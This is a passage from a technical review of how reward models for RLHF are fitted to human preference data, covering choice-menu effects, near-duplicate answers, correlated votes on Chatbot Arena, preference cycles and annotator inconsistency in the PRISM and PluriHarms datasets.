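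The alternative is to fit the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's formula to the first choice, removes the winner, and repeats with the rest. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that if people rank this way, fitting pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge on the right scores, but fitting the whole ranking makes better use of the data. The 60–40 population does not rank this way, and fitting pairs works better for it. The table assumes that people order equally liked answers at random.

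| What annotators record | How the developer fits it | Score gap | Predicted support for the majority's answer in a pair (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | Luce's formula | 0.29 for the minority | 43% |
| Best of three | Winner against each loser | 0.29 for the minority | 43% |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 for the majority | 67% |
| Full ranking | All pairs | 0.41 for the majority | 60% |

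Full rankings also have a statistical advantage. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* that recovering an order is intrinsically harder from winners alone than from full rankings, and that the difficulty depends on how often the least successful option wins.

Developers can still get the scores wrong by keeping only some of the pairs. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that under the Plackett–Luce model, a developer who compares the answer in one position with any lower answer must compare it with all of them and give those pairs equal weight. Otherwise the estimates can stay wrong even with unlimited data. Keeping only the best and worst answers from each ranking breaks this rule. Suppose three answers have strengths of 2, 1 and 1, so that the first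 should beat either of the others two times out of three. In the best-against-worst pairs, it wins three times out of four. The estimated order is still correct, but the score gap grows from ln 2 to ln 3. Which pairs to keep also depends on how people choose. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, recommend using all pairs equally when the random variation in utilities is symmetric.

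Even when trained on every pair of answers, a reward model can rank the minority's favorite first if another answer is a slightly worse copy of it. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and C is a copy of B with an added mistake. The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 60% for A and 70% for B. B therefore gets the highest score, and the model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. This reversal resembles the attraction effect, but it comes from fitting the model, since nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

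In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained by RLHF almost always gave the majority's favourite when there were two options, but switched almost entirely to the less popular of the two when a third was added. A policy based on maximal lotteries, a voting method that chooses a probability distribution no other option can beat by majority on average, gave the majority's favourite in both cases.

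*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model to pairs of answers is not robust to near-duplicates. The researchers instead weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-duplicates split one weight between them. They tested this on descriptions of Paris, with GPT-4o-mini simulating annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, while the weighted scores barely changed. The researchers added the duplicates themselves and draw no conclusion about how common they are in practice. The weights also depend on a measure of distance between texts, so a developer has to decide which differences matter.

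### When the learner assumes the wrong menu

All these methods assume that the developer knows which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot that learns from human choices is wrong about this. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, bigger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

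The robot uses a version of Luce's formula. The term for the chosen option is the same whichever menu the robot assumes, so the error comes entirely from the sum over the menu. The robot counts some options as rejected that the person never considered, or leaves out options that the person did reject.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in simulated 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best path from a random menu of paths. The robot inferred from that choice how bad lava and delay were, then planned its own path. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true menu. Each row below averages 24 cases.

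| Menus that contain the best path | Robot's assumed menu | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Part of the true menu | 0.04 |
| Both | The true menu plus extra paths | −0.04 |
| Both | Overlaps with the true menu | −0.001 |
| Robot's only | The true menu plus extra paths | 0.23 |
| Robot's only | Overlaps with the true menu | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the menu did not change the robot's behaviour. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same option from either menu, swapping the true and assumed menus reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

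The last row shows the worst cases, with regret as high as 24.7. They occur when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, while the robot assumes a menu that contains that path and several better ones. The robot then infers that the person wanted to take a long path through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a menu that is too large rather than too small, since this makes the worst case less likely.

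That advice is less reassuring when people overlook options systematically. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that stopped short would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered paths that stopped short, and its regret was 0.67. Annotators could cause a similar error by skipping long answers. Suppose a menu holds two short and two long answers of equal quality, and half the annotators read only the short ones while the other half read all four. Each short answer will be chosen three times as often as each long one, and the reward model will score short answers higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Splitting the choices into pairs gives the same gap.

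The menu can also depend on who is choosing. An assistant that has adapted to its users offers different people different answers, so their choices reflect both their tastes and what they were shown. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that ignoring this can bias estimates of preferences, and that information about the choosers can correct the bias under certain assumptions. In data on hotel bookings and commuting, the correction made people's choices look more consistent with stable preferences. Some apparent menu effects in records of everyday choices may therefore come from differences in who saw which menu. Developers can avoid this problem in labelling studies by assigning menus at random.

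## Whether comparing answers two at a time avoids the problem

Most preference data consist of pairs. When an annotator sees only two answers, no third answer can split their support or act as a decoy, so the reversals that Luce's formula can produce on longer menus do not arise. But giving each answer one score also implies the product rule, under which the results of A against B and of B against C fix the result of A against C. This rule holds only if nothing about A's rival matters except its score. When two answers are nearly the same, annotators compare them on the few details that differ, so the rival answer is itself part of the context that affects their choice.

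### Why near-copies get clearer verdicts

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work. One answer compares a vaccine to a wanted poster, and another describes antibodies step by step. Some annotators like analogies and others don't, so their choice depends largely on taste, even if one answer is somewhat better. Now suppose both answers use the wanted poster analogy, in almost the same words, but one gets a fact wrong. An annotator's opinion of the analogy applies equally to both, so the choice depends on the error.

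A random utility model expresses this through correlation. Let each answer's utility be its score s plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise in A and the noise in B. The difference between the two utilities has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As ρ rises, more of the noise cancels out and the same score gap produces a more lopsided vote. If A's score is higher by half of σ, A wins 64% of the time when ρ is 0 and 87% when ρ is 0.9.

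A single score per answer cannot fit a mixture of such pairs. Suppose A and B are near-copies with this gap and a correlation of 0.9, and C is an unrelated answer with the same score as B. A beats C 64% of the time, and B and C each win half the time against each other. Under the product rule, A would then beat B 64% of the time, but it actually does so 87% of the time.

### The evidence from Chatbot Arena

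Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people separate similar options more sharply in two-way choices. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether people do the same when comparing language models, using 1.8 million votes on 129 models from the voting site Arena (also called Chatbot Arena). Arena's leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Many of the models are closely related, such as versions of one model released on different dates or models of different sizes from one generation.

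The researchers classified every pair of models by relationship before looking at any votes. They then fitted

log-odds of i beating j = k × (s(i) − s(j)),

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models and free to differ for each kind of relative. A k above 1 means that votes are more decisive than the scores predict. Leaving out ties, they found a k of 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes within one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

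For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. The researchers made this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents, which checks the result without relying on the fitted scores. For unrelated models, the head-to-head log-odds were on average 0.99 times the log-odds implied by the shared opponents. They were 1.28 times as large for versions of the same model, 1.23 times for different sizes, and 1.10 times for same-lab pairs.

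If k reflects correlated noise, it equals √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between related models and ρ₀ is the correlation between unrelated ones. The three multipliers then correspond to values of ρ of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 if ρ₀ is zero, and to higher values if ρ₀ is positive. The noise may arise within a single vote, or it may come from voters differing in how much they like features that a whole family of models shares. The Arena data cannot distinguish these two explanations.

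*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also multiplies each pair's score gap by its own factor, but the factor represents how well annotators notice the relevant difference, which leads to a different prediction. A serious but subtle flaw can then split votes almost evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model would underestimate the gap in quality. If near-copies were simply hard to tell apart, votes between them should be less decisive than predicted, but on Arena they are more decisive.

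### Ties, later votes and wording

Near-copies do tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Leaving out ties could therefore distort the comparison. Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. A more careful treatment is Davidson's model, which makes the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie proportional to

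e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν,

where d is k times the score gap and ν measures how readily voters call a tie. Bakshi and colleagues let both k and ν depend on the relationship between the models, so that a higher tie rate would not pass for a higher or lower k.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main votes (April 2023 to August 2024), ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, all ties kept | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
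| Each tie counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Ties left out, new score for each model every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Later votes (April to July 2025), ties left out | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The figure for versions depends most on how the researchers handle ties, but every figure stays above 1. One correlation could in principle explain both patterns. If the utilities of two near-copies are correlated, voters will more often find them too close to separate, and when voters do see a difference, they will more often favour the better model. Bakshi and colleagues left a test of this explanation for later work.

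Arena includes a new model in many comparisons after its launch, often against its predecessor, and the weekly scores address this. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99, so launch timing does not seem to cause the effect.

The 2025 data cover 53 newer models but have only a thirteenth of the votes. Together, the three multipliers differ significantly from 1, but each on its own is uncertain. With a stricter minimum of 50 votes per pair, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The results are consistent with the earlier ones but are not precise enough to confirm their size.

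Similar wording may explain much of the effect. Bakshi and colleagues measured how much two models' answers shared distinctive words. In the 2025 data, k rose by a factor of 1.12 for each standard deviation of this similarity, and family labels added almost no information once it was accounted for. In a 2024 dataset that included the answers, similar formatting was the best predictor of decisive votes, and family labels still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets. These are correlations, and models from one family write alike for many reasons, but the results suggest that a developer could look for the problem by comparing the answers' text without knowing which model wrote each answer.

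### A correction that leaves the ranking alone

The multipliers fit a standard model called the nested logit, which puts similar options into groups, or nests. Here, versions are grouped by generation, and generations by lab. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. When two options come from the same nest, the model divides their score gap by λ, so k is 1/λ. The model is consistent only if k does not fall as the nests get narrower, and 1.12, 1.26 and 1.37 meet that condition.

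On held-out votes, plain Bradley–Terry scores left the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The three multipliers reduced this error to about 4%. A fuller correction, which added three parameters for ties, reduced the total loss on held-out votes by less than a thousandth, and nearly all of that improvement came from the tie parameters. When the researchers fitted the correction to the earlier votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 models, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

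The leaderboard order hardly changed either. The corrected and original rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places, largely because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two models were enough to estimate that win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimating it from plain scores based on votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes the lab collected.

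### From models to single answers

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't be used to tell whether a near-copy takes support mainly from the model it resembles, as the blue bus does from the red. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by showing four AI judges menus of three answers to 200 Arena prompts. One menu had answers from two related models and an unrelated one, the outsider. On the other, a different unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing the outsider over the remaining related model should be the same on both menus. They were about 10% higher when the near-copy was present (a log-odds shift of 0.10, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.16).

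That figure pools choices over all the prompts, which can create a menu effect that occurs on no single prompt. Suppose two related models are each three times as strong as the outsider on one prompt and equal to it on another, an unrelated model has these strengths reversed, and Luce's formula holds exactly on each prompt. Over both prompts together, the odds of choosing the outsider over the first related model are 0.5 when the third option is the unrelated model and 0.625 when it is the other related model. When the researchers compared choices within prompts, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

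There is less evidence from people. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, ratings were more strongly correlated between answers from versions of the same model (0.50) than between answers from unrelated models (0.14). But the shift in choices was clear only for two versions of Anthropic's Claude 2.

A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, whereas an Arena score covers a model's answers to many prompts. If the Arena effect came entirely from pooling prompts, reward models would not be affected. The effect remained when each model's score could vary across 20 prompt topics, but prompts within a topic still differ, so this does not rule out pooling as the cause. On the other hand, two answers from the same policy to the same prompt can be much more alike than the average answers of two models.

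Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect directly in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries that OpenAI released in 2020. Pairs of summaries from the same policy had a k of 1.17 relative to pairs of human and model summaries. But the estimate was only 1.02 in the training portion alone, and labels were less decisive for more similar summaries, the reverse of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the test inconclusive. The Arena study is therefore good evidence that single scores give the wrong odds between related models. It also gives reason to suspect that reward models do the same with answers, but this has not yet been shown.

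### What pairs cannot reveal

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer cannot learn the correlations from pairwise comparisons alone when utilities follow a joint normal distribution. For any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same probabilities for every pair.

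For example, if the car and the two buses have the same average utility, choices between any two of them split 50–50 however their utilities are correlated, so we couldn't tell from even a million pairwise choices whether the buses are alike. We could tell from choices among all three, because the car's share rises from a third towards a half as the buses become more alike.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result without assuming that average utilities are equal. Choices depend only on differences between utilities, and the unit of measurement is arbitrary. With three options, this leaves four unknowns, of which two are differences between average utilities and two describe how the utility differences vary. Comparing the three pairs gives only three choice frequencies. With n options, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

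Choices from menus of three fill the gap. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues start from the fact that whenever B beats C, either B is the best of the three or A comes first and B second. Hence

P(A, then B, then C) = P(B preferred to C) − P(B chosen from all three).

Pairwise and three-way choices together give the probability of every complete ranking. The researchers prove that these probabilities uniquely determine the averages and correlations, and they give a practical way to estimate both from limited data.

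Bakshi and colleagues got around the limit by assuming that all pairs with the same relationship share one multiplier, k. Without some such restriction, k explains nothing, because, as Xing points out, if each pair can have its own k, any scores that rank the winner of every pair above the loser fit perfectly. Each k can simply be set to the observed log-odds divided by the score gap. Ameli and colleagues had earlier fitted correlations between Arena models without using family labels. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, this more flexible approach predicted new votes less well than using a few multipliers for related models.

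Comparing answers two at a time avoids the reversals in preference that longer lists can cause, but it doesn't show which answers appeal to the same people.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Some patterns of pairwise choice cannot be matched by any score, whatever formula turns scores into probabilities. Suppose most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A score that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

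Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Political theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Any single ranking of the answers agrees with at most two of these majorities. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

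Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is exactly tied, some score matches every majority if and only if there is no cycle. If every answer lost to some other answer, moving from each answer to one that beats it would eventually return to an answer already visited, which makes a cycle. So without cycles, some answer loses to none and, because there are no ties, beats all the rest. That answer can be given the highest score and removed, and the same step repeated for the remaining answers.

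Their more striking theorem concerns how common cycles are. If a fixed panel of at least three people ranks n answers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, and so approaches certainty as n grows. For three people who rank at random, a short argument gives this result. With three answers there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. Now divide n answers into separate groups of three. Each group has its own independent chance of a cycle, so the probability that none has one is (17/18)^(n/3). With 300 answers, that is about 0.3%.

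Real people do not rank answers at random, and Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to rankings drawn from the Plackett–Luce model. Under that model, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so one score per answer represents the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel's majority often differs from the population's. The theorem also assumes that the strengths of all the answers stay within fixed limits, so as the number of answers grows, more and more of them are close enough in quality for a few votes to decide their order. Scores cannot match every majority in a panel with cycles, but a developer who wants to predict the preferences of people outside the panel would not want them to.

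In practice, annotators also compare only a few answers to each prompt, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A cycle among a hundred answers may involve just three that almost everyone would consider interchangeable, but it still counts as a failure under the theorem.

Whether cycles matter in practice is an empirical question. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that scores two answers together and can therefore represent cycles. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy for this model on cyclic preferences, where an ordinary reward model did much worse. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the cyclic part of preferences from the part that a ranking can represent. These results show that such models can learn cycles when the data contain them.

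Arena votes seem to contain few cycles that matter. Bakshi and colleagues tried a model of this kind with four extra parameters for each language model. None of the flexible models they tested reduced the overall loss by more than 0.02%, and predictions got worse for pairs of language models that were missing from the training data. Xing analysed a separate set of 15,001 decisive Arena votes and found a significant failure of the product rule. After allowing for sampling noise, this failure increased a Bradley–Terry model's loss by about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of at most one bit. It need not involve any majority cycles, since log-odds can fail to add up even when every majority agrees with one ranking.

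As before, the Arena evidence is limited because a language model's overall win rate averages over many prompts and voters, which could hide cycles among answers to a single prompt. The votes are therefore evidence that cycles aren't a major problem for leaderboards, but only weak evidence that they aren't one for reward models.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities, because its purpose is to find good answers and any score that ranks the answers correctly does that. This is exactly true in best-of-N sampling, where changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same answer on top. On this view, a k of 1.37 does no harm as long as the better answer still scores higher.

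To test this, they trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether an answer had won or lost its comparison, without showing them the other answer, and used the output as the answer's score. They ran over 12,000 experiments, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. When the scores were used to pick the best of 500 answers, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

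Sun and colleagues limit their claim to methods such as sampling, because reinforcement learning needs more than the order of the scores. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 1.5, which is better than always giving the middle one. If the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5, the order is the same, but the first policy averages only 0.75, which is worse than always giving the middle answer. The size of a gap also determines how far training moves the policy. Suppose decisive labels between near-copies raised a gap from 0.30 to 0.41, as a k of 1.37 would. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training could then multiply the odds of the better answer by about 61 instead of 20.

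The order itself can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of picking the better answer depends only on how much better it is, and near-copies break that assumption. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In one version, people prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. Most people therefore pick the better answer in every pair. Yet if the three pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry training scores B above A and predicts that only 47% of people prefer A to B. This happens because B beats C so often that its average win rate is 64%, compared with 60% for A. A classifier that learns how often each answer wins would make the same mistake.

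This is a milder form of the reversal that a slightly worse copy can cause, and it occurs only when pairs differ in how easy they are to judge. If every pair in the data had the same k, training would multiply all the scores by k and keep their order. The order is at risk when a dataset combines several samples from one policy with answers from other models, because some pairs are then near-copies and others are not.

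## Whether annotators judge the same content the same way twice

Menus and near-copies can mislead a reward model even if every annotator has settled preferences. But an annotator might also rate the same answer differently on another day, or react differently to two wordings of the same request. Collecting more labels helps if these changes are random, because they average out, but not if they depend on wording that the reward model never receives. Studies of AI labelling show that people's ratings of the same content do vary, but how often and why is much less clear.

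### Framing and constructed preferences

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known evidence that wording changes choices. Students chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about the programmes in terms of lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

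Psychologists call different ways of presenting the same choice frames. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. Each extra life saved matters a little less than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each extra death also matters a little less, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment couldn't show any one student reversing their choice. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 50% of people would choose the certain outcome under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

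Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes more broadly from two decades of such research that people often form a preference while they answer a question, instead of reporting one they already had. He illustrates this with a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that each answer has a real value to the annotator, that each label reports this value with some error, and that combining many labels reveals it. If annotators instead construct their preferences while labelling, the average label also depends on what the labelling session brought to their attention. Constructed preferences can still be consistent and useful. Someone who has never compared two explanations of vaccines has to work out a preference on the spot, but may do so in the same way every time.

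### Searching existing ratings for inconsistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the judgements used in RLHF may not be preferences at all. They searched two existing datasets for people who had given different ratings to the same or similar content. One is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and Bakshi and colleagues also used. People rated each answer in their conversations on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The other comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

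Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two prompts are in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. They paired prompts that scored above a cut-off and had ratings from the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | An AI's answer | The harmfulness of a prompt |
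| Similarity cut-off for prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |

Both datasets contain ratings of single items, whereas most reward models are trained on comparisons. Ratings can change without changing the comparison. Someone who rates two answers 60 and 80 on Monday and 45 and 65 on Tuesday has lowered both ratings by 15 points but still prefers the same answer. Kirk and colleagues warn that using a slider is more demanding than choosing between answers and adds noise to each person's ratings.

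### What the PRISM pairs contain

In the most striking case in PRISM, a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant rated this same reply 10, 50 and 100. Those three scores are hard to reconcile with a stable opinion of the reply.

Most of the 136 inconsistent pairs are weaker evidence, because the researchers required only the prompts to be similar. The answers were identical in 65 of the pairs, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, people used the slider as intended, giving different scores to different answers.

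The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, although the overall rate was only 20%. The higher figure probably comes from a much larger pool in the appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same cut-off. Because PRISM participants rated several answers to each message, a pool this large probably consists mostly of different answers to the same message. If so, its inconsistency rate mainly measures how often people think one answer is better than another.

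The 44 pairs with identical answers from the same model are the best evidence in the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as ratings from separate occasions, but some pairs may come from a single screen. In turns after the first, PRISM participants saw two answers sampled from the same model, which could easily produce the same short greeting twice. The three ratings of "Hi there!" must come from at least two screens, but the other answers on those screens could have affected them. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, so participants had a reason to rate answers relative to one another. Because of this menu effect, a plain greeting might get 100 beside worse answers and 10 beside better ones.

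Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Category | Pairs | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 points | A correct answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Rating error | 4 | 31.0 points | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
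| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | Agreement with a remark about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The average score differences are similar in the first two categories, so the researchers told them apart mainly by reading the exchange. They recorded no real preference if they could think of no reason to care about the answer, as with a greeting, and a constructed preference if they could see two reasonable ways to judge it. They report that every inconsistency on generic content fell into the first category, but this mostly follows from how they sorted the cases. Someone might care about a greeting, and dislike a chirpy one on one occasion but not mind it on another.

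The 57% figure for cases with no real preference is also a share of the inconsistencies only. Ghafouri and colleagues note that they did not examine consistent ratings, so they cannot estimate how often annotators lack a real preference across the whole dataset.

### Whether the reworded prompts are equivalent

The PluriHarms results come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests and that the other four should get different ratings. In one of those four, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Annotators rated the second more harmful, as the researcher expected, by an average of 22.7 points.

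The count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes such differences. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 pairs differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researcher considered correct. Only 31 ratings differed by that much in the opposite direction.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test of framing. Across them, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the results varied widely from pair to pair.

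| What both prompts concern | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app by reverse engineering | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding the safety controls of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The average for the app hardly changed, so the large differences in one direction must have roughly cancelled those in the other. A developer who averages many ratings would get nearly the same result from either wording. The average for the reactor fell by about 15 points, and collecting more ratings would only measure that gap more precisely. Only the reactor pair suggests that wording shifts the group's judgement.

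But the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but the second sounds more like a badly judged engineering goal. Li and colleagues also probably meant the two prompts to differ in harm, because they seem to be versions of the same starting prompt. To make the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, one at each level of harm from benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, with at most two from the same starting prompt.

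PluriHarms also has no baseline for ordinary variation, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. If 15% of people would move the slider by more than 30 points on an exact repeat, the 16.7% would be almost no evidence that wording matters. A better test would give each person both an exact repeat and a rewording, some days apart, and compare the two differences. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest that future datasets repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which they estimate would add 5–10% to the cost. Their follow-up survey of reworded items had only 15 participants, so it adds little evidence.

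### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Their measure of inconsistency here differs from the one used for the pairs. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent.

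This ratio can make careful annotators look inconsistent. Suppose two people rate the same prompts about weapons and privacy, with both mild and serious requests in each theme. One gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20. The other gives mild requests 20 and serious ones 90, whatever the theme. The first person's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1, so the second looks much less consistent, although both apply a clear rule. This problem applies to PluriHarms because it was built to contain requests at many levels of harm.

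It also affects the finding that consistent annotators are stricter. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. But people who treat a whole theme as dangerous, even its mild requests, would have both low ratios and high ratings. The result may therefore reflect a difference in how annotators judge harm rather than in how consistently they judge it.

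To measure the effect on verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so removing any half of the annotators would change some verdicts. The paper does not report the effect of removing a random half.

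### Whether the inconsistency is just noise

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that random inconsistencies average out over many labels. This is partly right, even for people with no preference. Someone who picks at random between two answers will choose each half the time, which equal scores represent well. Suppose 80% of people with an opinion prefer A, but one annotator in five answers at random. A then wins 74% of labels and still scores higher, though the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies are systematic and would survive averaging. That is true of framing effects in general, but only one pair of prompts in their data suggests it.

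Another objection is that richer statistical models can account for the noise, for example by giving each annotator a reliability parameter. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different problems need different treatment. A developer should discard a random answer but might keep a constructed preference and record the wording that produced it. They also point out elsewhere in the paper that no one can tell from a single label whether it came from a settled opinion, a passing thought or a careless click. A richer model therefore needs repeated or reworded items to learn from.

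The simplest objection is that annotators were not paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording, but they give no separate figures for attentive annotators. In PRISM, a greeting was rated 10, 50 and 100, which careless use of the slider would explain at least as well as the lack of a preference would. The difference matters to developers because clearer forms and better pay might reduce carelessness but would not give people preferences they lack.

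### Justifying a choice one did not make

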